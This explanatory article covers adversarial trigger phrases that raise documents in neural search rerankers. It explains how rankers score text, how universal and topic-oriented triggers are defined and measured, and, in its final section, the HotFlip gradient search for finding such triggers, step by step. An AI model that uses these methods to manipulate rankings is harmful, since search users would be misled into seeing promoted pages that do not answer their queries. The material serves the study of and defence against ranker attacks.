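# Universal and topic-oriented trigger phrases that promote documents in neural rankers

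## How neural rankers score documents

A search engine responds to a query with a list of documents, ordered to put the most useful ones first. Since about 2019, many of the strongest systems have used neural language models for the final ordering. These models can match a question to an answer even when the two share few words. However, adding a short phrase to a document can move it up the results, and some phrases do this for many unrelated queries. Researchers call such a phrase a trigger. Website owners have long tried to influence rankings, a practice known as search engine optimisation, and search engines have long countered the cruder tricks, such as filling a page with repeated keywords. Triggers exploit a newer weakness, the patterns that a neural model has learned in training.

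### The two-stage pipeline

A large neural model is too slow to run on every document in a collection of millions for each query. Search systems therefore work in two stages, as Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*. A fast first search picks the top candidates, usually 100 to 1,000, and a slower model, called the reranker, reorders only those.

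The first search usually uses BM25, a formula that gives a document points for each query word it contains. It gives more points for words that are rare in the collection, fewer for each repetition of a word, and fewer for matches in longer documents. BM25 treats the document as a bag of words, so it ignores word order and synonyms.

Reranking improves results a good deal. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) used a neural model to reorder BM25's top 1,000 passages, which raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.167 to 0.365. This measure averages one divided by the position of the first relevant result, counting zero if that result falls outside the top ten. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also retrieved 1,000 candidates with BM25, then passed the top 100 to a large language model (LLM) for reranking. On its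 main test set, BM25 alone reached an nDCG@10 of 0.51, and the best LLM reranker, the open-weight Qwen3-14B, reached 0.75. nDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards placing the most relevant documents highest within the first ten.

### Rerankers that read one document at a time

Nogueira and Cho built their reranker on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The input is a single sequence containing the query, a separator token and the passage. BERT turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens in the sequence. A small final layer converts the list at a special position at the start of the input into one score, the probability that the passage is relevant. The system scores each candidate this way and sorts the candidates by score. This type of model is called a cross-encoder because the query and document pass through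 it together. A bi-encoder instead processes the query and document separately and compares the two results, which is fast enough for the first search.

monoT5 does the same job with a model that produces text. T5, also from Google, takes a string of words as input and generates another string as output. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, gave it a fixed template: the word "Query:" and the query, the word "Document:" and the document, and finally the word "Relevant:". They trained the model to continue with "true" for a relevant document and "false" for any other. To obtain a score, they took the raw values, or logits, that the model assigned to these two words as its next output and ignored the rest of the vocabulary:

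$$P(\text{relevant}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

In an example from *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024), monoT5 assigned a probability of 0.11 to the passage "Fleas live a long time. Buy flea remedies here." for the query "How long do fleas live?" The low score is reasonable because the passage, though on topic, doesn't answer the question.

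The choice of "true" and "false" is partly a convention. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin tried replacing the pair with "hot" and "cold", and also tried swapping the two words so that "false" marked a relevant document. With the full training data, the mean reciprocal rank fell only slightly, from 0.355 to 0.353 and 0.340. With only 20,000 training examples it fell further, from 0.261 to 0.216 and 0.235, which they take as a sign that the model uses prior knowledge of the words. The label words therefore have some meaning for the model apart from the task, and they appear in the same input as document text written by an outsider.

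### Rerankers built on large language models

An LLM can rank documents with no special training if the prompt describes the task. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Perić and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of doing this.

In the pointwise format, the prompt contains the query and one passage and asks whether the passage answers the query. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", computed as in monoT5. In a variant, the model estimates how likely the query is as a question written about the passage. Both methods need the model's logits, so Podolak and colleagues consider them unsuitable for closed models such as GPT-4.

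In the pairwise format, the model reads two passages in a prompt and picks the more relevant one. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of passages, so implementations usually run a sorting algorithm that skips pairs unlikely to affect the top of the list. In setwise ranking, the model picks the best passage from a small group, often three or four, which gives the result of several comparisons at once.

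In the listwise format, the model receives a numbered set of passages and writes out their full order, such as "2 > 3 > 1", without producing scores. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced a sliding window to fit long candidate lists into the prompt. With a window of 20 and a step of 10, the model first orders passages 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on up to the top. A passage that starts in last place can reach first place in one sweep if it ranks in the upper half of every window on the way.

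| Reranker | Documents in one input | Output | Inputs for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT cross-encoder | One | Probability of relevance | 100 |
| monoT5 | One | Probability of "true" against "false" | 100 |
| LLM, pointwise | One | Probability of "yes" against "no" | 100 |
| LLM, pairwise | Two | The better of the two | 4,950 if each pair meets once; far fewer with sorting |
| LLM, setwise | A small group | The best of the group | Depends on the sorting method |
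| LLM, listwise | Up to about 20 | A complete order | 9 with a window of 20 and a step of 10 |

A cross-encoder, monoT5 or a pointwise LLM scores each document separately, so text added to a document can change only that document's score. In the other three formats, the added text is in the same prompt as the competing documents and can also change how the model treats them.

Older rerankers are still close to newer ones in quality. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, the largest monoT5 reached an nDCG@10 of 0.718 and GPT-4 reached 0.756 when reordering the same 100 BM25 results for each 2019 TREC test query. Findings about monoT5 and BERT are therefore still relevant, since a search provider might reasonably choose these models, particularly because they cost much less to run.

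### What training rewards

Nogueira and Cho trained their BERT reranker on one passage at a time. Training reduced a loss that falls as a relevant passage's score approaches 1 and a non-relevant passage's score approaches 0.

Many other rankers learn from pairs. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, trained theirs on a query with one relevant and one non-relevant document, and widened the margin between the two scores. RankNet, a common loss of this pairwise type, makes the requirement explicit. If $s^+$ is the score of the relevant document and $s^-$ that of the other, the loss for the pair is

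$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the relevant document scores 2 and the non-relevant one scores 1, the loss is about 0.31, the same as for scores of 12 and 11. Reversing the scores raises the loss to about 1.31. Pairwise training thus requires only that a relevant document outscore a non-relevant one for the same query. A score of 12 has no meaning on its own, and training never compares documents across queries. The model can reduce the loss with any feature of the text that separates the two documents, and the labels don't indicate which feature it should use.

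The source of the training pairs also matters. In the most widely used training set, according to Craswell and colleagues, people marked only relevant passages, often just one per query, so whoever trains a model has to supply the non-relevant examples. Nogueira and Cho drew theirs from BM25's top 1,000 results. Nobody checked these, so some presumably answer the query. The preferences can also come from a model. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* had ChatGPT order 20 passages for each of 10,000 queries and then trained a much smaller cross-encoder on those orderings with RankNet, which yields 190 pairs per query.

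### How much of a document the model reads

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Nogueira and Cho cut the query at 64 tokens and shortened the passage until the whole input fit. This rarely affects short passages, but full web pages often exceed the limit. Wang and colleagues kept only the beginning of each long page, which they describe as common practice. A phrase after the cut has no effect on the score because the model never receives it.

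Nogueira, Jiang and Lin split each full-length document into overlapping windows of ten sentences, scored every window separately and gave the document the score of its best window. The position of a phrase therefore matters less, but one high-scoring window is enough to give the whole document a high score.

Newer LLMs accept much longer inputs. In their tests of individual comparisons, Yin and colleagues cut documents at 8,000 tokens, and few web pages are that long. Prompt length still limits how many documents a listwise reranker can order at once.

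### The data

Most of the rankers in this literature were trained on MS MARCO, a collection that Microsoft built from Bing search queries. The passage version contains 8.8 million paragraph-length texts, taken from the top ten Bing results for about a million queries, with roughly 500,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage for training. The document version contains 3.2 million full pages. Its labels come from the passage labels, so a page counts as relevant if it contained a passage that answers the query.

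Researchers mostly test on the Deep Learning tracks of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These tracks reuse the MS MARCO collections but judge a small number of queries far more thoroughly. NIST assessors graded passages from 0, for irrelevant, to 3, for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A passage with grade 1 is related to the query but doesn't answer it. The 2019 track has 43 judged queries for passages, and the 2020 track, described in *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021), has 54. Both supply 1,000 BM25 candidates per query for reranking. A study that uses both sets can test a trigger on tens of thousands of query-document pairs but only 97 different queries, which is limited evidence that the trigger works for any query.

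ClueWeb09 is a 2009 web crawl. Its commonly used portion contains about 50 million pages, most of them longer and messier than MS MARCO passages. Wang and colleagues used 200 queries on it alongside their MS MARCO tests, which gives some idea of how much a result depends on short, clean text.

### What an attacker controls

The attacker in this research publishes a document and wants more people to see it. For example, a company that sells flea remedies may want its page to appear whenever anyone searches for fleas. The attacker can edit their own page but cannot choose what users type, change the ranker or its instructions, or edit competitors' pages.

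Attackers' knowledge of the ranker varies more. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score. Wang and colleagues work in this setting and concede that the parameters of a real search engine's ranker are hard to obtain. The setting is more plausible where a provider uses a publicly released model without changing it. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only what the system returns. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workaround, in which the attacker sends many queries to the target, collects the ranked lists and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. The attacker then searches for an attack on the surrogate in the hope that it also works on the original. Parry and colleagues' method requires no weights,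 surrogate or particular query. At most, it requires the wording of the ranker's prompt, which is public for monoT5.

A trigger aimed at the reranker can help a document only if the first search has already returned it. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish ranking attacks, which move a document within the candidate list, from retrieval attacks, which try to get it onto the list. Suppose the flea company adds a phrase that would raise its page's reranker score but contains none of the words in a user's query. The phrase does not raise the page's BM25 score, and may lower it slightly by making the page longer. If the page was not already among the candidates, it still won't be, and the reranker will not score it.

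The experiments mostly avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues, Parry and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues all alter documents that the first search has already found, so their results describe movement within a fixed list. The importance of a reported gain depends on the length of that list. A rise of 50 places covers half of a 100-document list, but in a list of 1,000 it may leave the document hundreds of places below anything a user will read.

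## What makes a trigger universal, topic-oriented or query-specific

Researchers classify triggers by the range of queries and documents for which they must work, because a phrase that promotes almost any page for almost any search is far more useful to an attacker than one that promotes a single page for a single search. The range also determines what an experiment must show, since success on one query is no evidence of success on unrelated ones.

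### Where the idea comes from

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted the idea from attacks on image models. They defined a universal adversarial trigger as a sequence of tokens that makes a model give a chosen answer when attached to any input from a dataset. One of their tests used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction (it conflicts with the first) or neutral. With the word "nobody" placed before the second sentence, one model classified 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. They chose the word on development data and measured its effect on separate test data.

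Such a trigger makes attacks easier, as they point out, because anyone with a copy of the phrase can use it without having access to the model at the time.

Their triggers cut accuracy on entailment pairs by about 90 percentage points in all three models they tested, but on contradiction pairs by only 8 to 19 points. They suspect that the models lean towards entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed word cannot increase the overlap with every possible first sentence. Rerankers also score a document higher when it shares words with the query, and no short phrase contains the words of every query. A phrase that raises scores for unrelated queries must therefore rely on something other than word overlap.

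### One pair, a group of queries, or everything

A query-specific trigger has to promote one document for one query. The flea company from the earlier example might only care about ranking higher for "How long do fleas live?" A topic-oriented trigger has to promote one document for a group of related queries, such as all the common questions about fleas. A universal trigger has to promote many documents for unrelated queries, so a flea company, a hotel and a tax adviser could all use the same phrase.

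| Kind | Queries | Documents | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-specific | One | One | Local, paired |
| Topic-oriented | A group on one topic | One | Group attack |
| Universal | Any | Any | Global, input-agnostic |

Papers use different names for these categories. Wang and colleagues call attacks on a given query local and attacks on a whole set of queries global. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same usage for methods that explain search models, where "local" refers to a single query and "global" to all queries without distinction.

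Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) formally defined the topic-oriented kind in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*. Given a group of queries on one topic, an altered document succeeds at level α if it ranks higher than the original for at least a share α of the queries. Its similarity to the original must also exceed a set minimum, so that the alteration is hard to notice. They describe their attack as a case of universal attacks because one alteration serves several queries. This use of "universal" is broader than Wang and colleagues' "global", which requires the same tokens to work for any query in the dataset.

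Some phrases don't fit neatly into one row of the table. A phrase might promote a single page for every query but have no effect on other pages. Another, such as a copy of the query, might promote nearly any page, but only for that query. A claim that a trigger is universal therefore has to cover both queries and documents.

### The objective behind a universal trigger

Wang and colleagues express the goal of a global attack as an average. Let $\Phi(q,d)$ be the ranker's score for query $q$ and document $d$, and let $d \odot t$ be the document with trigger $t$ added. To promote documents, the attacker looks for

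$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,d)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\Phi(q,\, d\odot t)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the query-document pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. (They print the version for demotion, which minimises the average instead.) For a query-specific trigger, a single pair replaces the average.

A trigger phrase can have a high average effect and still fail on most queries. Suppose a phrase changes the scores of four query-document pairs by +6, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The average change is +1.125, although three of the four scores fell. A phrase that adds 1 to every score has a lower average, so a search that maximizes the average change will pick the first phrase over the more consistent one.

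Scores are also not comparable across queries. They may spread over ten points for one query and two for another, so queries with a wide spread will probably dominate the average. One remedy, which Liu and colleagues used in their search for topic-oriented triggers, is to apply a fixed penalty whenever the altered document fails to outscore its next target for even one query in the group.

The choice of queries to average over also matters. Wang and colleagues updated their global tokens on all the queries they were attacking. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their method on the same data, which they consider reasonable for their task, and left new query groups to future work. A phrase found this way may be adapted to the queries used in the search. Wallace and colleagues' split between development and test data better supports a claim about any input.

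### Measuring success

The objective uses scores, but a website owner cares about ranks. Parry and colleagues, in their study of monoT5, define two measures over a set $P$ of query-document pairs. Mean rank change is the average number of places gained:

$$\text{MRC} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(q,d)\in P}\big(\text{rank}(q,d) - \text{rank}(q,d')\big)$$

Here $d'$ is the altered document. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means the document rose. The success rate is the share of pairs in which it rose by at least one place.

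For example, suppose someone adds a phrase to one document and checks its rank, out of 100, for four related queries.

| Query | Rank before | Rank after | Places gained | Gain as a share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0.56 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 5 | 0.06 |
| C | 95 | 99 | −4 | −0.04 |
| D | 70 | 20 | 50 | 0.72 |

The mean rank change is 101 / 4 = 25.25 and the success rate is 75%. Two queries moved by 50 places and the other two hardly moved, so no query's change was close to the mean.

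The last column corrects for the starting position, since a document at rank 70 can rise by at most 69 places. Wang and colleagues call such a measure the normalised rank shift. Their formula divides the absolute change in rank by the list length minus the original rank. This suits demotion, because a document at rank 10 out of 100 can fall by at most 90 places. Applied to query A, it would give 50 / 10 = 5, but a share can't exceed 1. For promotion, the divisor has to be the original rank minus one, and the change has to keep its sign so that the fall on query C doesn't count as a gain. The average in the example is then 0.33.

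Liu and colleagues measure group success with QSR@a (query success rate at a), the percentage of altered documents that rise for at least a% of the queries in their group. The document in the example rose for three of its four queries, so it counts as a success for QSR@50 and QSR@75 but not QSR@100.

QSR@100 becomes harder to satisfy as the query group grows. If a phrase had a 95% chance of lifting a document for each query, and the chances were independent, it would succeed on all of six queries 74% of the time and on all of twenty only 36% of the time. Liu and colleagues say this is why their success rates are higher on ClueWeb09, where groups average about six queries, than on MS MARCO, where groups have twenty. They also report how often a document enters the top 10 or top 5, where users are most likely to see it, though the document in the example never enters either.

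The mean rank change and the share of pairs that improve can give conflicting results. Parry and colleagues tested a control phrase, made of an ordinary word and a nonsense word, on the smallest monoT5 by repeating it five times at the start of each passage. On the 2020 TREC queries, the mean rank change was +23.4 although only 49% of the pairs improved, because the gains were larger than the losses.

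A low success rate does not imply that most documents fell in rank. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested legitimate edits meant to make an LLM cite a page or product earlier in its answer. On retail products, placing a summary at the top of the document improved the citation rank by an average of 0.36 places. It improved 26.2% of the ranks, worsened 12.8% and left 61.0% unchanged. A success rate alone would count both the unchanged and the worsened documents as failures.

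Pooling all pairs also hides how success varies across queries. A success rate of 75% could mean that a phrase lifts three quarters of the documents for every query, or that it lifts every document for three quarters of the queries and none for the rest. In the second case the phrase isn't universal. Breaking down the success rate by query would distinguish the two cases.

### A simple model of a universal trigger

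A simple way to think about a universal trigger is to split the score into two parts:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{match}(q,d) + \text{bonus}(d)$$

The match depends on how well the document fits the query, but the bonus depends only on the document, so it is the same for every query.

Search engineers have long used this form. Older probabilistic models rank documents by multiplying the probability of the query given the document by a prior probability of the document, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *A Study of Factuality, Objectivity and Relevance* (2016) gave each document a fixed weight for how factual or objective it was and combined it with a query-dependent score. Parry, Lionis and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Relevance Posterior in Neural Information Access*, add a separately trained quality score to a ranker's output in the same way. They argue that neural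 rankers already mix the two parts in a single number, because the rankers' training labels reflect both.

In this model, an ideal universal trigger adds a constant to the bonus. A query-specific trigger mainly raises the match for one query-document pair, and a topic-oriented trigger raises it for a cluster of related queries. Real phrases can have several of these effects at once.

For monoT5, the constant is best measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "true" and the probability of "false". When Parry and colleagues put a relevance label at the start of their flea passage, its probability of "true" rose from 0.11 to 0.25, a gain of about 1 in log-odds. The same gain would lift a passage from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.90 to 0.96.

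How far a fixed bonus moves a document in the ranking depends on the scores of the competing documents. Suppose seven documents have scores of 9.0, 7.0, 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, and a trigger adds 0.5 to one of them. The last document would rise to 3.3 and move from seventh place to third, because the five lowest scores are nearly equal. The second document would rise to 7.5 and stay in second place.

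Parry and colleagues observed a similar pattern with monoT5. Among 1,000 candidates, documents near the top moved less than those around the middle, whether the injected words helped or hurt. They attribute this to added text having little effect on a passage the model already scores as relevant, which would mean that the bonus itself shrinks. But a constant bonus would produce the same pattern if scores were crowded in the middle of the list. Changes in raw scores, unlike rank changes alone, could distinguish these explanations.

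### If everyone uses the trigger

The experiments usually alter one document at a time and leave its competitors unchanged. Parry and colleagues, for example, simulate a single adversarial document in a standard collection. Such experiments measure the gain for the first person to use a trigger, which shrinks as others use it too.

In the list of seven, the last document gains four places if it alone has the trigger. Each document with the trigger gains three places if the last two have it, two if the last three have it, and one if the last four have it. If all five of the closely scored documents have it, the order doesn't change. The order also stays the same if all seven have it, because every score rises by 0.5.

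Puerto and colleagues tested wider adoption of their legitimate edits by giving an LLM up to ten documents per query and varying the share with the edit from 10% to 100%. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero at full adoption. The average change must be zero when every document has the edit, because a document can only gain a place in a fixed list if another loses one. The additive model makes the stronger prediction that no document moves in that case. An average of zero cannot confirm this, because it would also result if half the documents rose and the other half fell by the same amount. The experiment is also only a rough analogue, because the LLM read all the documents together and the edits changed their actual content.

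There are other reasons to expect universal adoption to change the order somewhat. The trigger's effect may depend on the surrounding text. A trigger at the start of a long page may also push the end of the page past the ranker's length limit, which could cut off the passage that answers the query. The score-based model also does not fit listwise rerankers, which produce no scores.

### Borderline cases

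Some triggers promote a document by repeating words from the query, as keyword stuffing did. About half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues' local attack chose for promotion were query words. Liu and colleagues tested a simple baseline that put random words from a group's queries at the start of the document. On MS MARCO, 94.9% of the documents rose for at least half of their group's queries, though only 33.9% rose for all of them. The baseline beat both of the gradient-based trigger methods they used for comparison. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), which attacks systems that retrieve documents for a text generator, uses a similar baseline that inserts one randomly chosen query from the topic. A test of a universal trigger should therefore include queries that share no words with it and preferably concern different subjects. For example, one of the five tokens that Wang and colleagues' global attack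 found is "earthquakes", which is ordinary evidence of relevance for a query about earthquakes. Only its effect on other queries could suggest that it is a universal trigger.

**Words that may be fair evidence of quality.** The same five tokens include "Wikipedia". Reference pages tend to answer questions, so a ranker could reasonably give a small bonus to pages that look like them. Parry, Lionis and colleagues show that such a bonus can be useful, using models trained to recognise relevant passages without seeing any query. Adding one of these models' scores to BM25 raised nDCG@10 on the 2019 TREC queries from 0.474 to 0.520, but adding them to SPLADE, a stronger neural first-stage retriever, lowered it from 0.731 to 0.714. In the reranked results, queries about definitions, biographies and exact quantities tended to improve, while open-ended questions sometimes got slightly worse.

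A bonus for a quality signal is thus legitimate in some settings. The word "Wikipedia" becomes a trigger when someone adds it to a page without improving the page. It is then a shortcut feature, a property of the text that raises the score without making the document answer the query. It is unclear whether "Wikipedia" was ever good evidence in this case. Wang and colleagues found that their recurring tokens were not frequent in the collection and had little statistical association with the relevance labels, and they left the cause open.

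**Phrases that only preserve rank.** Some added text serves the attacker without raising the page's rank. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, looked for ways to insert advertising with little or no loss of rank. Their measure, mean rank shift, has the opposite sign to mean rank change, so a positive value means that the document fell. With monoT5, text unrelated to the query lowered a document by 9.1 places out of 100 when placed at the start, but by only 1.9 at the end. With BM25, the document fell about 18 places in either position. Text with a mean rank change near zero does not meet the definition of a trigger, although it lowers a document less than other text of the same length. Whether a phrase counts as successful depends on whether the comparison is with the original page or with the page plus an ordinary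 advertisement.

Wallace and colleagues define a universal trigger as one that works on any input from a particular dataset, and they name triggers that work across datasets as a goal for future work. A phrase can therefore be universal on MS MARCO and useless on other datasets. It is hard to tell why a phrase fails on a second dataset if the ranker changes along with the data. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained a separate BERT ranker on each of their two collections.

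The same phrase can have opposite effects on different sets of queries, even when the ranker and the passages stay the same. Parry and colleagues inserted one short phrase at a random position in each passage and scored the passages with the large version of monoT5. The passages fell by an average of 5.7 places on the 2019 TREC queries but rose by 7.5 on the 2020 queries. Both results were statistically significant, so a test on either year alone would have given the wrong impression of the phrase's general effect.

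## Finding trigger words by gradient search

A universal attack looks for the phrase with the highest average effect over many query-document pairs. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²² possible five-token phrases, too many to test. Most published methods therefore use the ranker's gradients to pick out a few promising tokens and run the ranker only on those.

### Why words can't change in small steps

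An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change it gradually. The attacker uses the gradient to make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

A language model looks up each input token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. The gradient gives the direction to move a vector to raise the score. But the table has only about 30,000 vectors, and a vector that falls between them matches no token, so an attacker can't put it in a web page.

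One workaround is to take the small step anyway and then replace the result with the nearest real token. Wallace and colleagues tried this and found that it converged more slowly than the method they adopted. This is probably because the nearest token after a small step is often the one the search started from.

### The HotFlip estimate

The gradient method used to find trigger words comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that reads text one character at a time. The method estimates the effect of every possible character swap at once. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" moved a news story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

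Suppose one position in the trigger holds token $x$, with embedding $e_x$. Let $f(e)$ be the ranker's score when the vector at that position is $e$ and everything else stays the same. Near $e_x$, a straight line approximates the score:

$$f(e_v) \approx f(e_x) + (e_v - e_x)\cdot\nabla f(e_x)$$

Subtracting the current score gives the estimated gain from swapping $x$ for another token $v$:

$$\Delta(x \to v) \approx (e_v - e_x)\cdot\nabla f(e_x)$$

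The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. It is large when the move from $x$ to $v$ is long and points the same way as the gradient.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the character present and a 0 for every other character. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the entry for $a$ by −1 and the entry for $b$ by +1, so the estimated change is the derivative for $b$ minus the derivative for $a$. The two forms agree because a token's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so the derivative for token $v$ is $e_v \cdot \nabla f$.

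One forward pass gives the score, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every position in the trigger. Evaluating each candidate token then takes one dot product. Wallace and colleagues found that, for all the models they studied, checking the entire vocabulary this way took less computation than a single forward pass. Running the model on every single-token swap in a five-token trigger would instead take about 150,000 forward passes for each query-document pair.

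Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried the method on whole words. To preserve the meaning of the sentence, they required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. Under these rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 test sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A trigger search doesn't need these rules, because it adds words to the document and leaves the original text intact.

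### The search loop

For a universal trigger, the attacker wants the gain averaged over many queries. The estimate makes this easy. The candidate's embedding is the same in every pair, so the average of the estimated gains equals one dot product with the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_v - e_x)\cdot\nabla f_i = (e_v - e_x)\cdot\bar g, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f_i$$

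Here $f_i$ is the score for pair $i$. Wallace and colleagues based their search for universal triggers on this average, and Wang and colleagues adapted the search to BERT rankers. The loop has six steps.

1. Choose the length of the trigger and fill it with placeholder tokens. Wang and colleagues used BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word. Wallace and colleagues repeated the word "the".
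2. Add the current trigger to every document in a batch of query-document pairs, run the ranker and average the gradients at each trigger position.
3. For each position, rank the whole vocabulary by the estimated gain and keep the best few tokens as a shortlist.
4. Starting from the first position, put each shortlisted token into the trigger and run the ranker on the batch to get the true average score.
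5. Keep the best one or more versions of the trigger and extend each of them at the next position. This is a beam search, and the number of versions kept is the beam size.
6. Start again from step 2 with the best trigger found, and stop when the average score no longer improves.

The shortlist and beam are usually small. For word-level sentiment classifiers, Wallace and colleagues used a shortlist of 20 tokens per position and a beam size of 1. They raised the beam size to 5 for reading comprehension, and used 100 candidates and a beam size of 1 for GPT-2. They kept these values small because they had few GPUs, and suspected that larger values would give stronger triggers.

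Even so, exact scoring takes most of the computation. Wang and colleagues sampled ten low-ranked documents for each of 200 ClueWeb09 queries, which makes 2,000 query-document pairs. With five trigger positions, 20 candidates per position and a beam size of 1, one sweep over all the pairs would take 200,000 forward passes, compared with 300 million for the full vocabulary. Scoring on a smaller batch reduces the computation further, but a swap that helps on one batch may hurt on the next.

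The starting point seems to matter little. Wallace and colleagues tried other placeholders and several random restarts, and the final loss was similar each time. They concluded that many triggers work about equally well, so a single run finds only one of them.

The attacker may want to remove some words from the vocabulary before searching. Wallace and colleagues removed sentiment words when they attacked sentiment classifiers, since a word like "amazing" would obviously make a review look positive. For a ranker, the equivalent is to remove the words of the queries. Because models such as BERT split rare words into pieces, the search may choose two pieces that the model splits differently once they are written out as text. Wallace and colleagues wrote out the trigger after each swap and split it again, and found that this rarely mattered for triggers of three to six pieces.

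### What universality costs

A small example shows how a trigger search for one query differs from a search for several. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the placeholder sits at (0, 0). The gradient there is (2, −1) for query 1 and (−1, 3) for query 2. The shortlist contains two words, *a* at (0.5, 0.5) and *b* at (0.9, −0.2).

Because the placeholder's embedding is zero, the estimated gain is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient. For word *b* and query 1, this is 0.9 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 2.0.

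| Word | Gain for query 1 | Gain for query 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| *b* | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.25 |

An attacker targeting only query 1 chooses *b*, which is four times as good as *a* for that query. If one word must work for both queries, the attacker chooses *a*, because *b* lowers the score for query 2. The average gradient, (0.5, 1), gives the same totals of 0.75 and 0.25 in one step.

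The universal attacker gets only a quarter of the possible gain on query 1. If each query had its own word, query 1 would get *b* and query 2 would get *a*, and the average gain would be 1.5, twice what the shared word achieves. The shared word does worse because the two gradients point in largely opposite directions and partly cancel when averaged. If the gradients were identical, one word would be best for both queries, and sharing it would not reduce the gain.

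Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. Their per-query search moved documents further in the ranking than their global search on both collections, which they attributed to the global tokens having to suit every query.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated an attack on bi-encoders, the models that do the first search. The attack plants entire made-up passages in a collection. It sorts the training queries into clusters and runs a HotFlip search to build one passage per cluster. The attack succeeds on a query if any planted passage reaches the query's top 20 results.

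Against the retriever ANCE, a single passage optimized for all queries succeeded on 1.0% of questions that the search had not used. Ten passages, each optimized for its own cluster of queries, succeeded on 14.3%, and fifty succeeded on 34.5%. Some of the rise may come from simply having more passages, but smaller clusters also reduce the conflict between gradients when optimizing each passage. How well a single passage works depends heavily on the model. Against Contriever, a retriever pre-trained without relevance labels, one passage succeeded on 80.1% of the same questions.

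### Where the estimate fails

HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing a token by assuming that the ranker's score changes linearly as the embedding moves away from the current token. A neural ranker's score is nonlinear, and the distance between token embeddings is not small, so the estimate becomes less reliable the further a candidate lies from the current token.

The two-word example can also show this if we add a third word, *c*, at (1.0, 1.5) and suppose that the true average gain is the estimate minus half the squared distance from the placeholder.

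| Word | Estimated gain | Half the squared distance | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| *b* | 0.25 | 0.425 | −0.175 |
| *c* | 2.00 | 1.625 | 0.375 |

The estimate puts *c* far ahead, but *a* is the better choice, and *b* makes the ranking worse although its estimated gain is positive. Shortlisting all three and running the ranker on each identifies *a*, so the estimate only has to be accurate enough to get a useful word onto the shortlist.

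When Wallace and colleagues searched for a five-word trigger against a sentiment classifier, testing a larger shortlist of candidates at each position greatly improved the result. A larger beam made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably for reading comprehension.

The estimate also misses words that work only in combination. Suppose "New York" would raise the score but neither word would do so alone. The gradient for the second position comes from a run in which the first still holds a placeholder, so "York" may look useless and never reach the shortlist. Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced this problem by computing a new gradient after every swap, which requires an extra forward and backward pass for each version in the beam. A search that changes one token at a time will still stop at any trigger that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would help.

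Using monoT5's probability of "true" as the objective can distort the search in two ways, both of which are avoided by using the log-odds instead. First, the linear estimate of a swap's effect can give a probability above 1. At a probability of 0.5, the slope with respect to the log-odds is 0.25, so a swap that adds 4 to the log-odds has an estimated probability of 1.5, while the true probability is 0.98. Second, the slope flattens near zero. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 0.01, so in an average over the batch, a document with that score counts about 25 times less than one at 0.5, other things being equal. These low-scoring documents are the ones an attacker most wants to promote.

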